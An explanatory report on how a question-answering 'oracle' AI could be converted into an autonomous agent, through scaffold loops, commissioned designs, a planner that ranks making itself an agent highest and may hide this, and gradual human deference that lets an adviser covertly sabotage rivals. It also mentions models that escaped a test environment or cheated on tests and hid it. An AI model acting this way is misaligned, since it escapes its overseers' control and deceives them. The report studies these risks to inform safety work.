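# Asking a question-answering superintelligence to design autonomous agents

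## What an oracle is and how it could become an agent

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". An oracle does not send emails, move money, run programs or operate machines. A person asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki page on the forum LessWrong.

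Interest in oracles comes from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system, with free access to computer networks, laboratories and factories, might do great harm before anyone could intervene. Some people therefore propose an advice-only restriction, under which the AI may answer questions but take no other action. The oracle's holder is the person, company or state that controls it and decides what to ask it. The restriction appears to prevent the AI from acting directly on the world and to limit the holder to human speed, because people have to carry out whatever the AI recommends.

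The obvious objection is that the holder can ask the oracle how to build a system that acts. If the answer is good enough, the holder builds the system, which then acts autonomously in the world even though the oracle has only answered a question. This report calls this use of an oracle's answers "conversion".

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AIs into four types, which Katja Grace (2014) summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Bostrom defined a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour" (quoted in a comment on Grace's next set of notes, *Superintelligence 16*).

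The terms "oracle," "genie" and "sovereign" can apply to everyday systems. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle. Grace points out that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign if it made its own decisions, and one of her readers suggested industrial robots as present-day examples of genies and automated trading systems as examples of sovereigns.

The borders between the four types aren't firm either. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats oracles as a subtype of genies that obey only the command to answer. Grace would class an oracle as a tool, or as a genie if it is really a heavily constrained agent. She suggests replacing the four types with two scales. Goal-directedness is the extent to which an AI acts on a set of preferences, and oversight is the extent to which people have a continuing say in what it does.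 Oversight matters more for conversion. With an oracle, a person must act on each answer before it has any effect. With a genie, people can intervene between commands, and with a sovereign they may never intervene. A holder who converts an oracle gives up some or all of these chances to intervene.

Providing designs is also part of an oracle's purpose. Grace reports Bostrom's remark that anyone who plans to confine a genie very tightly might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead of actions.

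An agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions without a person approving each one. In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, Steven Byrnes (2019) treats an agent as the opposite of an oracle and says it might also send emails or control actuators, the motors and valves a computer uses to move things. A sovereign is an agent all the time, and a genie is one while it carries out a command.

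### What an oracle lacks

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, name three components of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions a system can take to change the world. Goal-directedness means having preferences about how the world should turn out and a drive to act on them. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning. In their view, an AI needs all three to pose the danger of escaping human control, and removing any one would address most versions of that danger.

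An oracle is fully intelligent but by definition has few or no affordances, or ways to act on the world. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has locked-in syndrome, a paralysis that leaves the mind intact and the body unable to act. Many such patients can answer questions by moving their eyes, which is similar to an oracle's situation. They also note that even an AI on an isolated computer has some affordances, because it interacts with its operators and they can act on what it tells them.

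The definition leaves open whether an oracle has goals. Bostrom allowed that it could be a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only by answering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the oracle proposal, argued in a passage of *Dreams of Friendliness* quoted by Grace that good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs. A machine that reliably finds them must therefore be steering towards a narrow target, and must steer its own learning and reasoning on the way. In his view, people overlook this steering because answering a question doesn't feel like wanting anything. The LessWrong page describes the resulting worry that a machine aiming at correct beliefs would do better with more computing power, and so has a reason to acquire it.

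Grace thinks improbably good output is not enough to make a machine dangerous, because a program that describes the consequences of a plan can choose its words for their accuracy and ignore their effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, from a classifier whose training rewards only accurate probabilities, which has no such preference. The classifier would acquire one if its makers gave one class twice the weight of another. Yudkowsky's argument does establish that an oracle optimises something, but whether it optimises anything beyond the answer depends on how its makers trained it. Bengio and colleagues have proposed a design, Scientist AI, that aims to avoid goals altogether. The dispute matters less to whether an oracle can be turned into an agent than one might expect, since whoever holds the oracle can supply a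 goal from outside.

### Three routes from answers to actions

The simplest way to turn an oracle into an agent requires no design. In a 2012 post that Grace quotes at length, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described how little separates software that advises (a "tool") from software that acts (an "agent"). Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky meant this to be reassuring, because programmers who can separate the two steps can always choose the summary. But whoever holds the tool can also write a short program that reads the summary and executes the action.

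Bengio and colleagues describe such a program as one way in which a user could turn a question-answering AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. It runs in a cycle:

1. The holder writes down a goal and gives the program some means of action, such as a command line, a bank account or a robot arm.
2. The program asks the oracle what an agent with this goal would do next.
3. The oracle answers.
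4. The program carries out the answer.
5. The program adds the result to its record, includes the record in the next question, and returns to step 2.

Let G be the goal, h the record so far and O the oracle. The next action is a = O(G, h). The world returns an observation o, the program appends the pair (a, o) to h, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the goal is to keep a hospital's network running during an attack. The first question contains the goal and the latest server logs, and the oracle recommends blocking a range of addresses. The program blocks them. The second question includes new logs, which show that the attack has moved to another entry point, and the oracle recommends a different response. After a few thousand rounds, the network may be safe, and people may not have read any of the answers.

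Programmers call this kind of software a scaffold. The oracle never breaks the advice-only restriction, because each time it receives a question and returns an answer. Yet the oracle and scaffold together meet the definition of an agent. The command line provides the affordances, and the holder's text provides the goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that goal-directedness also requires a persistent state that keeps track of the goal over time. An oracle that retains nothing between questions has no such state, but the scaffold's record supplies one.

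An oracle that gives only probabilities can also be made into an agent. A taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, reproduced on the LessWrong page, separates advisors, which work out what people ought to do, from predictors, which estimate how likely various outcomes are. With a predictor, the scaffold lists possible actions, gets an estimate of how likely the goal is after each one, and executes the action with the highest estimate. This takes more questions, and someone or something has to draw up the list, but the cycle is otherwise the same.

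Some safety researchers would also use this loop to build an agent deliberately. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the Scientist AI design, in which a scaffold receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. Before any action runs, a guardrail compares its predicted harm with a safety threshold. If a holder leaves out the guardrail, the same agent can act without this check.

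A more ambitious holder asks for the design of a new agent. The answer might consist of a network architecture, a recipe for the training data, the code that runs the training and a set of tests. The holder rents computers, trains and tests the system, and asks the oracle about any failures. The holder then gives the finished agent a task and access to the tools it needs. From then on, the agent can run without the oracle. This is the main practical difference from the loop, which stops as soon as someone switches off the oracle or blocks its answers.

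A scaffold also holds its goal in plain text, and every question and answer can be logged for people to inspect later. A trained agent's goals come from its training and are stored in its numerical parameters, and they may differ from the ones its makers intended. The amount an oracle can say in each answer matters too. An oracle limited to yes or no would need about a million answers to convey a million-bit program, whereas one that writes freely could do so in a single reply.

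The holder can also ask for a physical system, such as an automated factory. The oracle supplies drawings of the machines, a layout, a list of materials and the control software. The holder finds a site, buys or makes the parts and employs people to assemble them. When a machine jams, someone describes the fault and asks what to change. Once the plant works, its software directs production without anyone approving each movement. During construction, people fill the scaffold's role in the loop by carrying out an instruction, reporting what happened and asking for the next one. Bengio and colleagues describe something similar when they warn that a user could ask how to build a dangerous new weapon and keep telling the AI what they observe after each step.

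A new explosive or pathogen, however, has no goal and makes no choices, so a holder who obtains one from an oracle has misused the oracle without turning it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues list bioweapons, explosive devices and propaganda as harmful uses of an AI's answers, and list the making of an agent as a separate danger. A drone that selects its own targets is an example of both.

### The conversion argument

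What the routes have in common can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The oracle can produce a working design for a system that acts autonomously.
2. The holder can build that system.
3. Once built, the system acts without further questions.
4. Nothing stops the holder from asking for the design.

It follows that the holder of an oracle can obtain an autonomous system while the oracle keeps to the advice-only restriction throughout.

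The premises fit some routes better than others. For the loop, the first two are nearly trivial, since the design is a page of code and building it takes an afternoon. The third holds only in the sense that no person has to ask anything more, because the scaffold constantly queries the oracle. For a new agent or a factory, the third premise is literally true, but the first two are less certain. An oracle might be unable to design a system that works, even after fifty attempts, and a holder might lack the computers, materials or staff to build it.

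The fourth premise differs from the others because people can choose to make it false. A guardrail could block certain questions, and a law could forbid asking them. Bengio and colleagues recommend both and stress that technical measures alone will not be enough.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is only about what someone with an oracle can do. To show that restricting the system to answering questions is worthless, one must also assume either that the restriction's only use was to keep autonomous systems out of the world, or that converting an oracle into an agent is so quick and easy that the restriction's other uses disappear. Much of the disagreement about oracles is over these assumptions.

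### The AI's power and the holder's power

Restricting the AI to answering questions serves two purposes, and converting it into an agent may defeat one but not the other. The first is to limit the AI's own power, so that a system with bad goals cannot act on them. Failure here would mean a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI that acts against their wishes. The second is to limit the power of whoever holds the AI, which might be a government or a company that wants to crush its rivals.

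Restricting a superintelligence to answering questions can at most limit how much power its operator gains and how soon. Good advice makes people stronger even when they carry it out slowly and by hand. *From Superinelligence* (so spelled), an unsigned set of notes on Bostrom's comparison of the types, describes oracles, genies and sovereigns alike as sources of great power that might give their operators a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

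If a state asks the oracle for a pathogen and makes it, the state gains power but no AI does. If it asks for an agent instead and gets an obedient one, the state can act at machine speed. The AI side of the restriction has still held up reasonably well, because the oracle can only answer questions and the agent does what its owners tell it. If the agent is disobedient, control passes to a machine and the state may end up weaker than it began. The loop is the most direct threat to the AI side because it executes the oracle's own answers, so an oracle with hidden goals can act without a person reading each recommendation first.

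Formal work on safe oracles mainly addresses dangers from the AI itself. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) aim to show that a suitable training process is unlikely to produce a predictor whose errors combine into a harmful plan. They argue that a system can predict what an agent would do without becoming an agent that chooses its predictions for their effects. Their guarantee covers dangers that arise within the predictor, but it does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor or the safety of agents that someone builds on top of it. They state that the predictor could still form part of an agentic system.

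## The view that the restriction fails once the holder asks for an agent

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a short version of this view. As Grace summarises it in *Superintelligence 15*, each type of AI could more or less emulate the others, so the types differ in how people would try to keep them safe, not in what they can ultimately do. Grace explains that this is because people can use one type to make another. A sovereign can wait for orders, as a genie does, a genie can accept a command to answer a question, and an oracle can tell its holder how to build either. Bostrom also thought that anyone able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI, so the holder may already have most of what they need to build an agent.

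Bostrom says "ultimately," so his claim treats two systems as equally capable even if one needs ten years of construction work to catch up. The claim supports the premise that an oracle can supply a working design for an agent, but it is little evidence of how soon the holder could build it.

An oracle built to answer whatever its holder asks would not refuse to design an agent either, so the holder could get one unless somebody else intervened. In a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom warned that the operator's power might be illegitimate even if the oracle worked exactly as intended. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already warned in 2012 that the first group with an oracle would gain immense power. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer in Grace's reading group, thought this danger counted in favour of some autonomy, because an autonomous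 AI could at least refuse a genocidal command.

### A planner that recommends itself

Stuart Armstrong argues that the holder may not even need to ask for an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a post that grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey, concerns a "tool AI" that finds the best plan for a given goal. An oracle that answers planning questions does the same job. The argument has five steps:

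1. The holder asks for the best plan to achieve a goal.
2. The plan must be realistic and stay within the holder's resources, such as energy, money and social power.
3. The best plan is the one that uses those resources most effectively.
4. The AI is itself one of the resources, and an unusually good one, since it is intelligent and might be able to improve itself.
5. For almost any goal, therefore, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal.

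The title uses "want" loosely. The planner only has to rank plans in a way that gives a high score to running itself as an agent, and it can do this without wishing to be free.

Suppose a storm has cut power to 100,000 homes, and the electricity company asks its oracle how best to restore it within ten days. The company values success at $20 million. The oracle scores each plan by multiplying its chance of success by $20 million and subtracting its cost. With some assumed figures, the ranking looks like this:

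| Plan | Cost | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire contractors to work under the existing managers | $6 million | 60% | $6 million |
| Ask the oracle for a repair schedule every morning and have crews follow it | $3 million | 75% | $12 million |
| Connect the oracle to the control room and let it direct crews and switches | $2 million | 90% | $16 million |

Running the oracle as an agent ranks first by $4 million. It costs less than the daily schedule, which succeeds 75% of the time, so it would stay first as long as its own chance of success was above 70%. It would drop to last place if the company had no remotely controlled switches and needed a month to install them.

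The ranking can also change once it accounts for disasters. Let q be the extra chance that the agent causes a disaster, and L the cost of that disaster. The agent plan beats the daily schedule only while q × L is below $4 million. For a $2 billion disaster, q must be below 0.2%. The oracle will subtract this expected loss only if its makers, or the person asking, have included disasters in the score.

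If the company forbids the agent plan, the daily schedule comes first. Armstrong anticipated this too. The AI might arrange for people to consult it often and always follow its advice, which he counts as an indirect way of making it an agent. A complicated plan might also turn the AI into an agent as a side effect, or copy its software into an agent design. Depending on the preferences its programmers gave it, the AI might have a reason to hide this part of the plan.

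Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than the earlier one he modelled it on. It depends on the planner recognising itself as a resource, and a reader pointed out that this requires some awareness of its own internal workings and how they might change. When challenged to be more specific, Armstrong replied that he could certainly construct a toy case in which the tool's best plan is to become an agent. He accepted that the real question was how far the toy case carries over to the real world. A holder who wants to turn the oracle into an agent can easily get around the self-recognition requirement by listing the oracle among the available resources.

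### "Suggest a plan and stop"

Another reader objected that tools are passive. A tool told to do a finite task and stop should not create an agent that continues it, because that would violate the instruction to stop. For example, a tool asked for a million paperclips would not turn itself into a permanent paperclip maker. The reader compared this to Google Maps, which doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells.

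Armstrong replied that the one plan the tool suggests before stopping could be a plan for making the tool an agent. The electricity company's oracle could print that plan and halt. The oracle would have obeyed completely, and nothing would happen until an engineer connected it. The engineer might well do so, since the plan has the highest score.

The objection is stronger when the instruction to stop applies to the task. An agent that went on reorganising the grid for years would be a poor answer to a request for ten days of repairs, but one that shut down after ten days would satisfy it. Armstrong also distinguished stopping an algorithm from ensuring that its hardware and software have little effect afterwards. The connection to the control room would still be available for another job after the agent shut down. He conceded that a tool that minimised its impact would have little impact,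 but thought this unhelpful while nobody knew how to build one.

Google Maps is safe in this respect for a different reason. It searches only among routes, and no route amounts to an instruction to connect Google Maps to the steering wheel. An oracle limited to such a narrow set of answers would never recommend itself, but it also couldn't do much of what people want from a superintelligence.

The stopping rule may therefore protect a holder who doesn't want an agent, at least if the holder reads the plan carefully, but it doesn't protect against a holder who wants one. Armstrong assumes that the AI could design a working agent and that its controller could build it. He addresses the premise that nothing stops the holder from asking, because a question about power lines could lead to an agent that nobody asked for.

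### Why holders would choose agents

The conversion argument is only that a holder could obtain an autonomous system. Gwern gives reasons to expect that many holders would. The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the gains from speeding up part of a process. If people account for a share s of the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/s.

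Suppose a decision takes ten hours, nine for analysis and one for human review. An AI that does the analysis a thousand times faster cuts the total to just over an hour. Making the AI even faster would save almost no more time, but removing the reviewer would cut the total to about half a minute. Gwern's own example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. However fast the program becomes, decisions can never be more than twice as fast as they are now while the overseer remains, which would be crippling against rivals without overseers. As the AI improves, the reviewer accounts for more of the delay, and a holder may accept an agent with worse judgement because it is so much quicker.

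People can also stop improving decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, this history is a poor guide to decisions where people disagree about what counts as winning, but a much better one to trading or some kinds of combat.

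Grace also argues that a daily check on an AI that does an enormous amount of work in between might be a small burden, but that having a person understand every decision about how the AI allocates its internal resources would make it extremely slow. She adds that overseen systems may struggle to compete even when oversight benefits society overall, especially if its main benefit is to prevent unlikely disasters. A company that drops the reviewer gains an advantage every day, and may go years without the disaster the reviewer was there to prevent.

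Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations, and fear of rare or correlated failures, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them would remain. Byrnes replies in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that society has to solve this coordination problem at some point, and that doing so would be easier at the oracle stage.

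### Whether agents are also more intelligent

Gwern's other reason for expecting agents to win is that the ability to act makes an AI better at learning and answering questions. His argument, which he calls a trivial proof, is that an agent can match a tool by only communicating, and can do better by taking other actions when they would help. The best agent therefore matches or beats the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useful and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

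One case he gives is active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it learns from. Suppose the correct label changes from "no" to "yes" at some point on a line. Locating that point to within a thousandth of the line takes on the order of a thousand labels if the examples are chosen at random, but only about ten if the program always asks about the middle of the remaining interval. He also cites the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by training on records of human games but became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that the records did not contain.

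Most of this evidence counts against systems more limited than an oracle. Gwern defines tools partly as systems that can learn only from data someone else has collected. He treats decisions about which part of an input to examine, how long to compute, and which training examples to use next as actions. An oracle can make all of these decisions and still output only answers. AlphaGo's self-play took place inside a computer, so an oracle's makers could use the same method without giving it any power over the world.

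Agents still have an advantage when learning requires contact with the world. Gwern describes a robot arm learning to grip an object. A collection of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, but an arm that can try its best guess and adjust will eventually succeed. An oracle could propose each movement for a person to carry out, but it would learn at that person's pace. So any gap in intelligence between agents and oracles comes largely from the same human delay as the economic gap.

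Neither argument shows that an oracle can design a good agent, or that its holder can build one. Gwern explains why a holder would want an agent, which also gives reason to doubt that competing holders would keep restraining themselves voluntarily. That motive is open to dispute, since K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is on Gwern's reading list, predicts that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

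### How approval wears away

A holder can also gradually convert a question-answering system into an agent without deciding to. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, so in practice the AI controls the company, even though it is still confined in theory.

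Deference of this kind can be reasonable. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two options 99% of the time and a manager does so 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, one of them is right. The adviser is right and the manager wrong in 9.9% of all decisions, while the reverse happens in 0.9%. A manager who overrules the adviser will therefore be wrong eleven times out of twelve, and will have to explain those mistakes. After a few years the company might approve routine advice automatically, and later keep human review only for the largest decisions.

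The calculation holds only while the adviser's errors are honest and its record is relevant to the decision. Being right about a thousand product launches is little evidence that an adviser should be allowed to write the company's security software. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows a strategic adviser's recommendations into increasingly questionable decisions. The adviser also writes code that is too hard for people to understand, and this code quietly sabotages rival AI projects. Google becomes the dominant world power without ever formally releasing the AI.

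Sotala applies the same reasoning to upgrades in the discussion below *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He imagines a government or company that has gained from each improvement to its automated systems. When someone objects that the next upgrade would create an autonomous general intelligence, the organisation insists that the system would still be narrow AI, particularly if a competitor would benefit from any delay. No clear line separates the two, so the objector struggles to show that this upgrade is the one to refuse. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

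Other holders would release an AI on purpose. Sotala lists several motives, including competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical beliefs about the AI, confidence that it is safe, and desperation, as when someone close to death has little left to lose. With so many possible motives, it is harder to rely on every holder declining to ask for an agent. Gradual deference to the AI's advice is a weaker form of conversion. It can still defeat the purpose of keeping the AI from exercising power, because the AI's recommendations take effect without anyone really judging them. But while people still carry out the advice, the holder doesn't gain machine speed, and those people can still stop.

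### Oracles as agents with a narrow output

If an adviser can run a company through people who follow its advice, the difference between an oracle and an agent seems to be one of degree. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They accept that a system could in theory be very intelligent without agency, but they describe a question-answering model that interacts with a persistent world as already an agent. Its actions are the text it produces, and it has less control over its surroundings than other agents and can do less in a given time.

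A world is persistent in this sense if the effects of one answer remain when the next question is asked. The electricity company's schedule for Monday determines which homes lack power on Tuesday, and therefore what the managers ask that morning. On this account, turning the system into an agent expands its existing influence on the world from a page of advice each day to perhaps thousands of commands a minute.

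Genewein and colleagues add that even an oracle whose only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors has an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable, or to steer its users towards easier questions. Describing oracles as limited agents weakens the idea that an AI that outputs only text cannot influence the world, though it does not settle whether a real oracle would have such a goal.

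The same report bears on whether an oracle could supply a working agent. It discusses AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. No real computer can run AIXI, but theorists have found that a predictor could in principle do most of the hard computation, and that adding explicit planning and decision-making would then yield a general agent. If practical systems resemble the ideal, the holder of a superintelligent predictor already has the difficult component. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how closely present scaffolds match the ideal. They expect economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight, and think the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous.

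Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers can keep an advanced AI a tool. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AIs through training and cannot make them docile just by wanting to. Training for effectiveness rewards whatever works, which tends to produce systems that are more driven and behave more like agents. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming problems and, according to users, sometimes hid it. Both models were doing tasks that let them take actions, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about a system rewarded only for accurate answers.

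Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that AI companies build agents deliberately, because customers want them and investors are excited about them. In July 2025, two OpenAI researchers said they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself. This directly supports the premise that a holder can build an agent, at least when the holder is a leading AI company and the agent is software. All of these authors only assume the premise when the agent is an automated factory or a weapon.

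## The view that the restriction still holds something back

Defenders of the advice-only restriction can accept that a holder could turn an oracle into an agent. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed this by email a year before Karnofsky published his case for "tool AI". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pointed out that anyone could connect an oracle to a scaffold, which he called a "master" program. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle about which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. When he asked whether adding such a program would be trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". He hedged because he was unsure whether software that only sends data could achieve as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person, though he thought it probably could.

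His case for tools therefore depends on how people behave. Someone has to decide to turn a tool into an agent, many people who have such a tool have good reasons not to, and others can guard against those who might.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky (2012) made the proposal in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it a carefully designed "Friendly" goal. He put the chance of disaster from releasing such an agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when people have no feedback to correct them with.

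A tool would provide that feedback. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky thought a general AI could work the same way, though he wasn't highly confident that its planning would be separable from its actions. If the tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. People could stop reviewing particular kinds of data collection once these had proved reliable. Such a tool is an oracle without goals, so it would have no motive to mislead its user.

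Yudkowsky replied the same year that a planner of this kind might be the best option, but that building it safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. Nobody knew how to make a program that understands what its user wants, predicts the consequences of any action, finds good plans and explains them. Even explaining a plan is difficult. If the planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people can't confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted.

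Judging plans by their effect on the user could make matters worse. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide. The report was accurate, and the patient's death met the request by getting rid of the disease at no cost.

These are reasons to distrust the tool whether or not anyone turns it into an agent. They also show what a person can contribute by checking the tool's advice before acting on it. A laboratory can make the recommended protein and test it on cells before treating a patient, without following the tool's reasoning. Yudkowsky left open how much human approval adds to safety, and admitted that he had made little progress in stating it precisely.

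Yudkowsky's argument was stronger on what programmers choose to build. Karnofsky had argued that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. Yudkowsky listed software that acts without waiting for approval: computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers keep a person involved when the person's advice is worth the delay. In the 2011 emails, Karnofsky had called connecting Google Maps to a car "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. Holders of a superintelligence won't limit it to giving advice simply because software tends to work that way, so somebody has to maintain the restriction.

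### A higher barrier and a line that outsiders can check

Byrnes argues in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that a restriction on oracles would be easier to maintain than one on safe agents. Suppose a company runs an agent that asks permission before important actions and limits its own impact. A rogue employee could delete those checks and change the goal, and the agent's planning, tools and network access would still work. An employee with an oracle would first have to add the missing parts. Byrnes thinks this barrier is "probably not that high", and that its height would depend on how the makers built the oracle and controlled access to it.

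How an employee can access the oracle probably matters more than how hard it is to build an agent around it. If the employee can send automated questions, a page of code is enough to run the oracle in a loop as an agent. The loop can't run at machine speed if someone has to type each question at a terminal in a guarded room. At three minutes a question, a task of 5,000 steps would take 250 hours, in view of whoever was on duty. The guards would be less useful against a single long answer containing the design of a new agent, which the employee could copy and build elsewhere.

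Byrnes also proposed a simple rule: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Outside auditors might be able to check compliance, for example by inspecting what the company has connected to the machine. To audit a supposedly safe agent, they would have to judge how much impact is too much, and the company could dispute every judgement. When a reader asked whether an assistant like Siri would become an agent if it could phone a hospital on request, Byrnes said it would, since the call is an action even if it might save a life.

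The rule has a gap because a camera can read a screen as well as a person can. A program could then carry out each answer and enter the next question. Auditors would have to check both what the machine displays and what is reading the screen.

A harder problem arises once the holder builds something from the answers. Byrnes wanted to outlaw only agents that model the world broadly and to leave narrow robots and automated systems legal, but he wasn't sure exactly where that line would fall. A holder with an autonomous factory could claim it was ordinary automation, and inspectors would face the kind of dispute the screen rule was supposed to avoid.

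Byrnes said that even the simple rule would be hard to enforce everywhere and forever, and would need other controls alongside it. He also assumed that researchers would succeed in making superintelligent oracles that answer honestly and don't manipulate people. One reader objected that this looked as hard as every other problem in the field. Byrnes replied that he was answering only the claim that safe oracles would be too uncompetitive to bother with. He had labelled the 2019 post "low confidence", and in 2022 he added a note that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The comparison between the two employees still seems sound, but it supports only the modest conclusion that misusing an oracle as an agent is at least somewhat harder than misusing an agent.

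### Intelligence without a general agent

A restriction is easier to maintain if people give up little by accepting it. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general agents offer no compelling advantage. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing a task such as translating text, designing a machine or developing a new service. A company with an unfamiliar problem can therefore order a new service for it and doesn't need a single system that can do everything. Specialised AI tools can also speed up different parts of AI research. In this model, agents are one class of product, and progress doesn't depend on them.

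Design is the service that matters most for conversion. Drexler argues that high-level design consists of separate subtasks that don't resemble the work of an agent. For a water pump, one program might propose shapes, another simulate the flow and a third estimate the cost. An engineer would then choose among the results, getting a superhuman design without anyone running a superhuman agent.

Drexler also disputes that oversight must cause the delays Gwern describes. He distinguishes taking part in AI research from guiding and monitoring it, which people can do without holding up each step. A monitor may still find a mistake only after it has happened, which is tolerable while the research stays inside a computer but much less so for a system that controls a power grid. Drexler accepts that applications in the outside world raise different concerns.

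He accepts that people could still build dangerous agents if services were available, and he lists this among the risks of his own model, along with the power that services could give to bad actors. Agents that extensively modify themselves would become easier to build even as they became less useful. But he expects them to appear in a world that already has superintelligent-level capabilities, which could help reduce the danger. If someone released an agent to attack hospital computers, for instance, the hospitals might already have defences designed by equally capable AI.

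This is reassuring only if many people have such capabilities and defence is not much harder than attack. A group can release a pathogen in a day, while vaccinating a population takes months even with a vaccine ready. Karnofsky was also less hopeful about how widely the capabilities would spread. He told Tallinn that the first reckless person to switch on a planning superintelligence would probably win, and that a week's lead might be enough.

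The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he thinks most of the intelligence will come from large models trained to predict fixed data. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation used to make GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, went into training the underlying text predictor. A small extra stage then turned it into a chatbot.

Barak's estimate also suggests that conversion would be cheap. If the computing for a predictor cost $100 million, the other 0.1% would cost about $100,000, so the holder of a predictor would already have paid for nearly all of an agent. Capable agents need more extra training than a chatbot did, and developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Still, a rogue employee or thief who couldn't get the predictor would have to pay to train one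 too, so it makes sense for anyone trying to prevent conversion to concentrate on protecting the predictor.

### A predictor trained to have no goals

Karnofsky and Byrnes both assume a system with no hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues give a detailed proposal for building one, called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

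Let D be the data, T a theory, X a question and Y a possible answer. The weight of each theory is

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits).

A theory gains weight by fitting the data and loses half its weight for every extra bit needed to state it. The probability of the answer is an average over all the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D).

Suppose two theories about a drug fit the trial results equally well, but one takes three more bits to state, so their weights are 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter theory gives a 1% chance of liver damage and the longer one gives 60%, the system reports about 7.6%. A system that picked the likelier theory would report 1%. In practice there are too many theories to list, so a neural network learns to approximate the weighted average, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates.

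Bengio and colleagues expect this system to have no goals, mainly because its training doesn't score the effects of its answers. Training adjusts the system's parameters to fit a fixed set of data, so the system gains nothing by influencing what happens after it answers. Each consistent question also has only one correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer for its effects. A question that assumes something impossible has no single correct probability, and the system is supposed to reject it.

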